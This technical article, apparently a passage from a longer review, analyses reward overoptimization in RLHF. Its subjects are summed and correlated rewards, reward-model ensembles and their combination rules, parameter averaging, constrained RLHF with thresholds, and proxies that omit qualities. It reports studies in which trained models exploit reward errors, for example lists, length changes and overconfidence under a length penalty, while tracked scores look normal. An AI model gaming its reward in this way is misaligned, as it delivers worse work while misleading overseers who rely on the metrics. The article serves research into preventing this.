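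Correlation can matter more than weight. If the same two components have a correlation of 0.5, the one with a weight of 0.1 receives 58% of its solo pressure and reaches its proxy point at 12 nats, because optimizing the other component also raises it. A score with no weight still receives a fraction of the pressure equal to its correlation with the sum, so training can still raise a reward that has been removed from the sum.

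### The same penalty instead of the same KL divergence

Developers often keep τ fixed when they add a reward. The components then shift by Σw/τ, and a component can shift more than it would if optimized alone. For example, two components with unit variances and weights of 1 each shift by (1 + ρ)/τ, so any positive correlation makes both shift more than the 1/τ they would alone.

At τ = 0.5, a component trained alone rises by 2 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 2 nats, safely short of a proxy point at 2.83. The table shows where it ends up in a sum at the same τ:

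| Correlation ρ | Rise with weights 1 and 1 | KL divergence | Rise with weights ½ and ½ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 2 nats | 0.5 | 0.5 nats |
| 0 | 2.0 | 4 nats | 1.0 | 1 nat |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 6 nats | 1.5 | 1.5 nats |
| 1 | 4.0 | 8 nats | 2.0 | 2 nats |

With weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the component rises by 3 standard deviations and passes its proxy point at a penalty that was safe when it was optimized alone. This is consistent with the result for equal KL divergence, because the sum has moved the model by 6 nats, and optimizing the component alone to 6 nats would have raised it by 3.46 standard deviations. Adding the second reward increased the total optimization pressure by more than enough to offset dividing it between the two rewards.

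Weights that add up to 1 remove this effect, because lowering both weights from 1 to ½ is equivalent to doubling τ. Each component then moves by (1 + ρ)/(2τ), which is never more than the 1/τ it would move if optimized alone.

This guarantee needs equal variances. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, also use weights that add up to 1, but warn that each objective's influence still depends on both its scale and its weight. Dividing the sum by its own standard deviation is a more thorough correction. The KL divergence is then 1/2τ² for every choice of weights and correlations, and no component moves further than it would alone.

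GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes a similar correction at every step. Under the local covariance law, a small step on the normalized sum raises component j by corr(r_j, R) times as much as a step of the same size on component j alone. To first order, comparing GRPO runs after the same number of steps therefore gives the same division as comparing them at equal KL divergence. A developer who adds a correlated reward has more reason to worry about faster overoptimization with a method that doesn't rescale the sum than with GRPO.

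### Assumptions that can fail

Real scores are often far from normal. A correctness check gives only 0 or 1, so its average can't rise by 3 standard deviations if the starting model is already right half the time. Its covariance with the other rewards also changes as the model improves. In the three-response example, correctness rises and then falls, which can't happen with normal scores because their covariances never change. Mroueh shows that when scores have somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution, the largest possible gain includes an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. A component may therefore reach its proxy point at a smaller distance than the square-root formula predicts.

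A weighted sum with nonnegative weights can produce only some combinations of shifts in its rewards. Other combinations would require a negative weight on a reward the developer wants to raise.

More seriously, the idea of a proxy point assumes that a reward's error depends only on that reward's own score. In practice, optimizing another reward in the sum can move the model toward responses that this reward scores inaccurately, without raising this reward's score.

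*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyzes a related problem for a single reward. In its example, the starting model usually gives a good response, with a true reward of 0, and occasionally a bad one, with a true reward of −1. The proxy reward scores the bad responses above the good one. Because bad responses are rare, the proxy looks accurate on a typical sample, but strong optimization makes the model give bad responses almost all the time.

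Adding a second reward can lead a model to exploit an error in the first reward that training on the first alone would never reach, at any KL divergence. Suppose we change this example so that 1% of the starting model's responses are too terse to be useful, but the helpfulness reward gives them the same score as all the others. Training on helpfulness alone then leaves their share at 1%. Now add a brevity reward that gives terse responses one extra point, with a weight of 1 and τ = 0.2. Their odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and their share rises to 60%. Average true helpfulness falls from −0.01 to −0.60, but the helpfulness score doesn't change, so tracking each component's score during training would not reveal the problem.

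Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed a similar side effect in a training run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a learned reward, with and without a length penalty. Without the penalty, the model's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels. With it, responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Under the covariance law, the overconfidence could arise if short responses tend to leave out expressions of doubt, because rewarding brevity would then also reward confidence.

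Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting responses.

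## Averaging several estimates of the same goal

Summing rewards should help most when they all estimate the same goal, as the reward models in an ensemble do. When the models have equal weights and scales, the benefit depends on how strongly their errors are correlated, how many models there are, and which rule combines their scores.

### How much error an average removes

Suppose J reward models score the same response. Write model j's score as q + eⱼ, where q is the response's true quality and eⱼ is the model's error. The average score is then q plus the average error ē. If every error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum of the errors contains J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average:

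Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

As the number of models grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second approaches ρσ², the shared error that adding more models cannot remove.

The effective number of models, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of models with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers the error variance only to 0.6σ², the same as averaging about 1.7 independent models. Adding more such models can't lower it below 0.5σ², which is the variance from averaging two independent models.

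| Error correlation ρ | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Real ensembles seem to belong in the lower half of this table. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) estimated that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They also cite a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine language-model judges from seven families gave the equivalent of about two independent votes.

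For normally distributed scores, the pressure formula gives the effect of averaging on training. Suppose true quality also has variance σ² and is independent of the errors. At equal KL divergence, replacing one model with the average of five at ρ = 0.5 raises the gain in true quality by 12% and lowers the rise in error by 33%. With independent errors, the figures would be 29% and 74%. Averaging therefore reduces the exploitation of errors more than it improves the responses.

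Errors of this kind only slow the rise in true quality. Overoptimization depends on errors in scoring unfamiliar responses, where the correlation may differ from the one measured on ordinary responses.

### Disagreement among the models

A developer can't observe the errors directly, but can observe how much the models disagree. Afrin and Shihab show why this is a weak warning signal. Split each error into a shared part c and an individual part uⱼ, all independent of each other. The average keeps all of the shared part but only a fraction 1/J of the individual variance:

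Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Measure disagreement as the variance of the J scores around their own average. If the models have no constant offsets from each other, its expected value is

(J − 1)/J · Var(u),

which does not depend on c at all. With five models and ρ = 0.5, the expected disagreement is 0.4σ² and the variance of the average error is 0.6σ². The two always add up to σ², so disagreement measures exactly the error that averaging removes. An ensemble can disagree a great deal and have an accurate average, or agree closely and be wrong.

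No other statistic computed from the scores would do better. Suppose five models all score any answer laid out as a list one point too high. The scores would be the same if lists really were one point better and the models scored them correctly. The two situations differ only in true quality, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish them.

Detecting shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or problems with known answers. Researchers often use a stronger reward model instead, but its errors look like errors that the whole ensemble shares. If the stronger model's errors have variance s² and are independent of the ensemble's errors, they add s² to the apparent variance of the average error and leave disagreement within the ensemble unchanged. The estimate of 1.5 effective models may be too low because it used a separate Llama-based reward model as the measure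 of quality.

Two stronger models would solve the problem if their errors were independent, because noise that affects only one of them does not contribute to the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors. Suitable pairs may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

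### The effect of searching harder

Best-of-n does not select a typical response, so the error of the selected response can be much larger than the variance alone suggests. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on its overstatement, the amount by which its average score exceeds its true quality. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the models have no constant offset on the prompt, then for n candidates

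expected overstatement ≤ √(2 · Var(ē) · log n).

With σ = 1 and 32 candidates, the limit is 2.6 for a single model and 2.0 for the average of five models at ρ = 0.5. With 1,000 candidates, the limits are 3.7 and 2.9. The limit for the average reaches 2.6 at about 320 candidates, about ten times as many as for a single model.

In general, an ensemble multiplies the allowed log n by its effective number of models. For large n, log n is close to the KL divergence plus one, so the allowed divergence grows by roughly the same factor. Here ρ is the correlation between errors. A factor of the same form delayed the proxy points of equally weighted rewards, but in that case ρ was the correlation between scores, which includes any true quality the rewards share.

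A limit twice as large applies to regret, the gap in true quality between the best candidate and the selected one. Afrin and Shihab checked both limits in simulations with normally distributed errors. They used 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, with 50,000 prompts for each. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average regret never exceeded 12% of its limit. The limits are therefore too loose to predict how much quality a developer will lose.

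With 32 candidates from one small language model, an ensemble of four real reward models had 33% less overstatement than a single reward model. With candidates from another small language model, it had 46% less. Regret was only 10% and 16% lower, respectively. The calculation for normal scores predicts this pattern, but the comparison used only one ensemble of four.

A more careful comparison tested every subset of five reward models on 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Selecting answers with all five models instead of one raised the share of problems answered correctly by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The language model that wrote the candidate answers was correct only 3% of the time, so any ensemble had few correct answers to choose from.

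### The minimum and the variance penalty

The mean is not the only way to combine an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. Besides the mean, they tried two conservative rules:

worst-case optimization: R = min(r₁, …, r_J)

uncertainty-weighted optimization: R = mean − λ · variance

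Here the variance measures how much the models disagree about one response, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose four models score a response 0 and the fifth scores it 6, while all five score a second response 1. The first response ranks higher by the mean, 1.2 to 1, but lower by the minimum, 0 to 1. It also ranks lower under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, which reduces its score to 1.2 − 0.5 × 5.76 = −1.68 and leaves the second response's score at 1.

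Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the labels. The five models in an ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In a second version, they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model by best-of-n, with up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats), and by PPO.

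Under best-of-n, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than single models did when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Using the ensemble's mean led to overoptimization only when the labels were noisy. Using the minimum or a variance penalty did not lead to overoptimization with either kind of label.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward. For the mean with noisy labels, the best coefficient was 0.1.

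The disagreement among the five reward models helps explain the difference. When PPO optimized the mean with noisy labels, the variance among the models grew about 2.5 times during training, but with the variance penalty at λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. Optimizing the mean evidently moved the language model toward responses that some reward models overrated, and the penalty prevented most of this.

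Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model added little. This is consistent with the effective number of models, which at ρ = 0.5 rises only from 1.6 to 1.7 when a fifth is added. The gains persisted with larger reward models and more data.

These results may be more favorable than a developer should expect because, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels came from the gold reward model instead of people. Reversing labels at random adds noise, but it doesn't add a consistent preference for long answers, lists or a confident tone.

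### Errors that survive in every model

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They also tested whether the source of the differences between models in an ensemble matters. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then build ensembles of five models with different pretraining, or of five that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

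All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data, but they diverged under optimization. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, each model chose the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining also scored each other's choices higher than models with different pretraining did, which suggests that they shared some of the errors behind those choices.

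Ensembles did better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In the same test, a larger reward model scored the summary chosen by a single reward model higher than one from the starting model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when the summary was chosen using the mean of five models that differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90.0% when the five differed in pretraining.

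The advantage was clearer in reinforcement learning on a dialogue task. The table shows the average score that the larger reward model gave to the trained model's responses, when the reward models in training had 220 million parameters:

| KL coefficient τ | Single model | Mean of five, different fine-tuning | Mean of five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
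| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Quality was already falling at τ = 0.05 with a single reward model, but with ensembles of differently pretrained models it was still rising there and fell only at 0.025. Part of this delay could come from the smaller spread of averaged scores, which makes the same τ a stronger penalty. But these ensembles also did better when Eisenstein and colleagues plotted quality against KL divergence, so weaker optimization does not fully explain the improvement.

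Even these ensembles left some errors in place. On the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency in news summaries, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so no way of combining their scores could have discouraged the changes. On the factual consistency task, ensembles improved little on single models.

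Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models are uncertain about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but extrapolate in the same direction far from their training data. They found that rank correlations between the models fell during training, so overall disagreement increased. This allows a variance penalty to work in many cases, but the models may still agree about the specific feature that training is exploiting.

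Automatic evaluation with the larger reward model probably missed some of the damage, because that model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and may have shared their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more cases where quality fell as the KL divergence grew.

### Averaging parameters instead of scores

An ensemble has to run every reward model on every response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Averaging the parameters of neural networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a network that doesn't work. It works here because the reward models start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough together during fine-tuning.

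This requirement rules out the most useful kind of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found, since models with different pretraining can't be merged this way. Ramé and colleagues instead vary the order of the data, the training settings and the checkpoint each reward model starts from.

They argue that averaging parameters suppresses features that only some of the models learn. In a simplified two-layer network, if a model learns a feature with probability p, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging the parameters gives it a weight proportional to p². A feature that one model in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its influence with averaged scores and 4% with averaged parameters. A feature that every model learns keeps all of its influence under both methods, even if humans would not endorse it. In line with this argument, when the researchers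 reversed 25% of the training labels, the merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the average of the scores did.

In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a language model trained against a merged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons judged by another language model. Quality still declined eventually, and merging ten models instead of six delayed the decline but did not raise peak quality. Ramé and colleagues also found that merging did better than averaging scores, but they averaged the scores of only two models to limit computation.

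### Later tests

More recent experiments have been less kind to the conservative rules. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the variance penalty as a competitor to their own method. They gave it three reward models, each smaller than the single model in the ordinary run, so that the total size was similar. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the trained model's response to a human-written reference:

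| Task and language model | Before training | Single reward model | Three smaller models with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

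The ensemble did worse on summaries every time. On general instructions, training on the single model made responses worse than the starting model's, while training on the ensemble prevented this but produced almost no improvement. Ono and colleagues found that larger reward models did not help for Pythia 1B, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that the summaries were poor because the reward models were smaller. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run, so the exact margins are uncertain.

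Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, compared all three rules using ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models trained on human comparisons. They tested the language models trained with each ensemble against a common opponent, a language model trained with their own reward model, rather than against each other. Against the strongest version of that opponent, the mean won 17.6% of comparisons and lost 22.0%, the variance penalty won 13.7% and lost 23.9%, and the minimum won 11.5% and lost 28.3%, with ties in the rest. The mean did best even though the experiment used PPO with the same KL coefficient of 0.01 that had favored the conservative rules in Coste and colleagues' study.

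### When conservative rules are worth their cost

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight among the models toward those with low scores, at a price of β for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

R = −β · log(average of exp(−rⱼ/β)).

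A very large β penalizes any shift in weight so heavily that the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, which gives the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, and exactly so if the possible scores are normally distributed.

The approximation can fail badly for lopsided scores. For the response that four models scored 0 and one scored 6, β = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5. The exact formula gives 0.22, but the variance penalty gives −1.68, which is lower than any of the five scores. This kind of penalty can lower a response's combined score because one model scored it unusually high, even if the response is good and the other models scored it too low. The variance estimate is also crude. Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at 71% for five models with normally distributed scores.

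The minimum can do better or worse than the mean, depending on how the errors are distributed. For five models with normally distributed errors and ρ = 0.5, the error of the minimum has a variance of about 0.72σ², compared with 0.6σ² for the mean. These are the variances you would get by averaging about 1.4 and 1.7 independent models, respectively. The minimum does much better when errors are rare, large and upward. Suppose each of five models has an independent 20% chance of overrating a trick by 5 points. The mean overrates the trick by 1 point on average, but the minimum overrates it only if all five models do, which happens about once in 3,000 cases. If all five have the same flaw, both rules overrate the trick by 5 points.

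This fits much of the evidence. Coste and colleagues found that the conservative rules helped most with noisy labels and a weak KL penalty. Noisy labels cause large errors in individual models, and a weak penalty lets the policy move far enough to reach outputs where those errors occur. In the best-of-64 test on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did slightly better than the mean with their smallest reward models and worse with their largest. On the 120 mathematics problems, the mean of five models selected 12 correct answers, while the minimum and the variance penalty each selected 13, too small a difference to favor any of the rules.

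The minimum also needs more careful calibration than the mean. Training on comparisons leaves each model's zero point arbitrary, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. If one model scores two responses 10 and 11 while another scores them 1 and 0, the minimum always comes from the second model, so the first has no influence. The mean doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to every response's score doesn't change their ranking. Different zero points also inflate the variance, and unless the models otherwise agree, the amount differs between responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

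All three rules multiply the computation needed for scoring. Fu and Xue's ensemble of four took about four times as long to train and had about four times the delay per batch. A developer could use the same resources for a larger reward model instead. In the best-of-64 test, the mean of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining had a win rate of 85.0%, almost the same as the 85.3% of a single 3-billion-parameter model. When the five smaller models differed only in fine-tuning, the win rate was 81.4%.

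## Adding rewards that measure different qualities

Rewards for different qualities can't replace each other as the models in an ensemble can. Each has its own proxy point, and the best level of one may depend on the level of another. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* as the first study of overoptimization in weighted sums of such rewards.

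### Two rewards for dialogue

They trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations. Given a snippet of conversation, the model wrote the next utterance. Two rewards compared its reply with the one in the transcript. METEOR measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns the reply to the same category as the original, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

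The gold reward was an average of six other text metrics, half measuring overlap with the transcript and half meant to capture diversity. Moskovitz and colleagues chose metrics that would lead to overoptimization of both rewards, and did not try to model human preferences. The study can therefore show how two proxy points interact, but it provides little evidence about how often summed rewards have proxy points.

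To find each reward's proxy point, they trained on that reward alone with PPO and no KL penalty, using five random seeds. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell as the optimized reward increased.

### Separate and joint proxy points

They then plotted the gold reward from all ten runs against both rewards at once and fitted a smooth surface to the points. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the proxy points found for each reward separately.

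A run that trains on METEOR alone also changes the intent score, so it follows a single path across the surface. Its proxy point is the highest point on that path, and a better combination may lie elsewhere. For an invented example, let a and b be the rises in two rewards, in standard deviations, and let the gain in gold reward be

2a − a² + 2b − b².

The gold reward is highest at a = b = 1. If scores are normal and the rewards have correlation ρ, training on the first reward alone until it rises by a also raises the second by ρa. The gold reward then peaks at a = (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ²), and by symmetry, training on the second reward alone gives a proxy point with the same value.

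| Correlation ρ | Separate proxy point of each reward | Gold gain with both rewards at that value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.92 |

At ρ = 0.5, training on the first reward alone takes that reward past its best value, because the second reward is still rising toward its own best value and adding to the gold reward. At ρ = −0.5, the gold reward peaks too early because the second reward is falling.

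Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference between separate and joint proxy points to correlation between the rewards, but they did not vary it. Uncorrelated rewards can produce the same difference if they interact in the gold reward. For example, when ρ = 0, subtracting ab from the formula above moves the joint optimum to a = b = 2/3 but leaves the separate proxy points at 1.

The surface is also uncertain. Ten runs with 20 gold evaluations each give about 200 points, most of them near two paths, while a full polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients. However, the peak stayed in the same region when the researchers used only five evaluations per run.

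### Why fixed weights suit one training length

Moskovitz and colleagues also point out that the best fixed weights depend on how long training lasts. With fixed weights, training keeps raising a reward past its proxy point as long as the other rewards have not reached theirs.

Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have equal variances, and the gain in gold reward is

4(2a − a²) + (4b − b²).

The first reward has its proxy point at a = 1 and the second at b = 2. The first also adds more to the gold reward at the start. If the scores are normally distributed and the optimization is exact, the rewards rise in proportion to their weights, and the KL divergence is (a² + b²)/2.

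| KL divergence | Gold gain with weights 2 and 1 | Gold gain with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 2.5 nats | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 nats | −28 | 0 |

A developer who tuned the weights on very short runs would favor the first reward. With those weights, a run to 2.5 nats would earn less than half the gold reward available at that distance. Weights of 1 and 2 bring both rewards to their proxy points at 2.5 nats, but more training with the same weights pushes both past those points. A KL penalty could stop the run at the right distance, but the developer would have to tune the penalty as well.

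### Weights that change during training

The alternative that Moskovitz and colleagues propose is constrained reinforcement learning, which gives each reward a threshold θ instead of a fixed weight. The main objective is to stay close to the starting model, and the thresholds are conditions on the solution. Lagrange multipliers, written μ, turn the conditions into terms of a sum:

−KL(trained model ‖ starting model) + μ₁(E[r₁] − θ₁) + μ₂(E[r₂] − θ₂).

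The algorithm alternates between adjusting the language model to increase this expression and adjusting the multipliers to decrease it. Each multiplier rises when its reward's average is below that reward's threshold and falls when the average is above it.

For fixed multipliers, this is the KL-penalized objective for the sum μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ with τ = 1. So the model still trains on a weighted sum at every step, but each weight now changes with the level its reward has reached.

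The study compared five methods:

| Method | Objective | Role of the proxy points |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a sum with fixed weights, near a target KL divergence | None |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize squared distances from the proxy points, with fixed weights | Targets |
| All-PPO | Maximize a sum with fixed weights, subject to a KL limit | Upper limits |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Lower limits |
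| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Exact values |

In μ-PPO, a multiplier can't be negative, so once a reward passes its threshold, its weight can fall to zero but no lower. The reward may still keep rising if it is correlated with another whose weight is positive. ξ-PPO allows negative weights, which some pairs of targets require. Training can then lower a reward that has exceeded its target.

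Unlimited multipliers made training unstable, so the researchers kept each weight between 0 and 1 in μ-PPO and between −1 and 1 in ξ-PPO. With two rewards, the weight on staying close to the starting model was 2 minus the sum of the reward weights. For example, weights of 0.8 on intent and −0.3 on METEOR give staying close a weight of 1.5.

### Comparing the methods

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest gold rewards, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The differences among the five methods were at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. PPO and PPO-SAT used the best fixed weights from ten tuning runs each, the same number of runs that the constrained methods needed to find the proxy points.

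In μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain μ-PPO's slightly lower result. All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods. Its objective rewards the model for raising scores that its constraints are meant to limit, and its multipliers oscillated during training.

Further tests of ξ-PPO used different thresholds. Lowering them by 10% made the gold reward rise faster at first but level off lower. Raising them by 10% led to overoptimization, because the algorithm kept prioritizing the rewards over staying close to the starting model. The joint proxy point also worked better than the two separate ones. This result is stronger evidence for the joint point than the fitted surface alone, because it comes from new training runs.

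The researchers had tuned PPO and ξ-PPO for runs of 128,000 steps, and they then trained both methods for three times as long. ξ-PPO kept its gold reward more stable overall than PPO did, which supports the argument about fixed weights. But one of ξ-PPO's three runs became unstable after about twice the normal length. Its METEOR score dropped below the threshold, and its gold reward dropped too.

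Such failures are possible because the theory guarantees, at best, that averages over all of training converge, while the final model may keep oscillating. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses convergence of the final model, but its thresholds are minimum levels of performance, so it does not use them to stop a reward at its proxy point.

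### How far the results reach

The experiments used a small, old model and mostly two rewards, neither of which was a learned model of human judgment. The gold reward was also a poor measure of reply quality, so a higher gold score doesn't show that people would prefer the replies. In one conversation, a speaker says that a university has rejected them, and the original reply expresses sympathy. The PPO model answered "What were you trying to hide" and then replied to itself, and got a gold score of 0.62. The ξ-PPO model answered "What did you do?" and scored 0.65.

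*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of the constrained method for a reward model based on a large language model. This version uses only one reward, so it can't show how several proxy points interact.

All of these methods need gold evaluations to find the thresholds. To make the search more efficient, Moskovitz and colleagues tried searching within a single run, measuring the gold reward whenever the model reached a new pair of thresholds. This achieved strong results in 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for PPO including its tuning runs. But the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good pair.

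The search also beat PPO with three rewards. But the third reward was BLEU, another measure of word overlap and one of the six metrics in the gold reward. Raising BLEU directly raised part of the gold reward, so this is a weak test of whether the method works with more proxies.

Human examples can supply reward targets without a gold metric. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) train a model to match the reward given to a human-chosen response to the same prompt. The model loses reward for scoring either above or below this level. With several rewards, they put the squared differences from the targets on a common scale before adding them, so the developer has no weights to tune.

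They tested the method on summaries, using a learned preference reward and a penalty on length:

| Source of the summaries | Preference reward | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen examples | 4.14 | 40 |
| Matching the preference reward only | 4.17 | 138 |
| Matching both rewards | 4.23 | 39 |
| Maximizing a sum with a tuned weight | 4.68 | 50 |

Matching the preference reward alone left length uncontrolled, and adding the length reward fixed this. The tuned sum came as close to the examples as matching did on a language-model judge's ratings, so matching's main advantage was needing no search for weights. The experiment does not show whether matching delays overoptimization on this task, because maximizing the preference reward had not led to overoptimization either.

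### Qualities left out of the sum

A threshold can stop a reward at its proxy point only if the reward is in the sum. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens to qualities that no reward measures. In the paper's model, a person values L attributes of the world, and an AI system optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. The proxy measures those attributes perfectly, so any harm comes from leaving out the others.

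The model assumes that more of any attribute is better and that resources are limited, so the attributes compete. If optimization settles, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and increase the proxy by using the freed resources to raise a measured one.

This state isn't necessarily bad, because the gains could outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two further conditions, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. The first condition is that changing the state far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute brings less benefit per unit of resources as it grows. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

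Their example is a system that recommends content. The person values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16. If the system optimizes a proxy that contains only revenue and engagement, the total value first rises to 20, when all four attributes reach 5. It then falls to 14.1 as revenue and engagement rise to 7.1 and the other two drop to zero.

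Adding diversity to the proxy improves the final state. Revenue, engagement and diversity end at 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3, but well-being still falls to zero. The general theorem still guarantees eventual harm if the proxy omits even one attribute that can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. A KL penalty is a crude version of this, since it discourages all changes in the model's output, harmful or not.

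The other is to update the proxy during optimization. At each point, it should contain the attributes that add the most value per unit of resources. If the system wastes no resources and takes small enough steps, this guarantees improvement until the best omitted attribute adds as much value per unit as the measured ones. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right choices at first, but once all four attributes reach 5, optimization should stop or the proxy should change.

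### What an added reward does to the remaining omissions

Adding a reward can protect the quality it measures and still harm qualities that remain unmeasured. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an AI system that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. The system gives some weight to what the developer wants and some to what the evaluation measures. They prove that each unmeasured quality gets no more effort than the developer would choose, and usually less.

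In a numerical example, four qualities are equally valuable, and the level of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The two sources of motivation count equally. The best division gives each quality 25% of the effort. If the evaluation measures two qualities, those two get 40% each and the others get 10% each. If it also measures a third, the three measured qualities get 31% each and the last one drops from 10% to 8%. Overall quality improves because the third quality gains more than the others lose.

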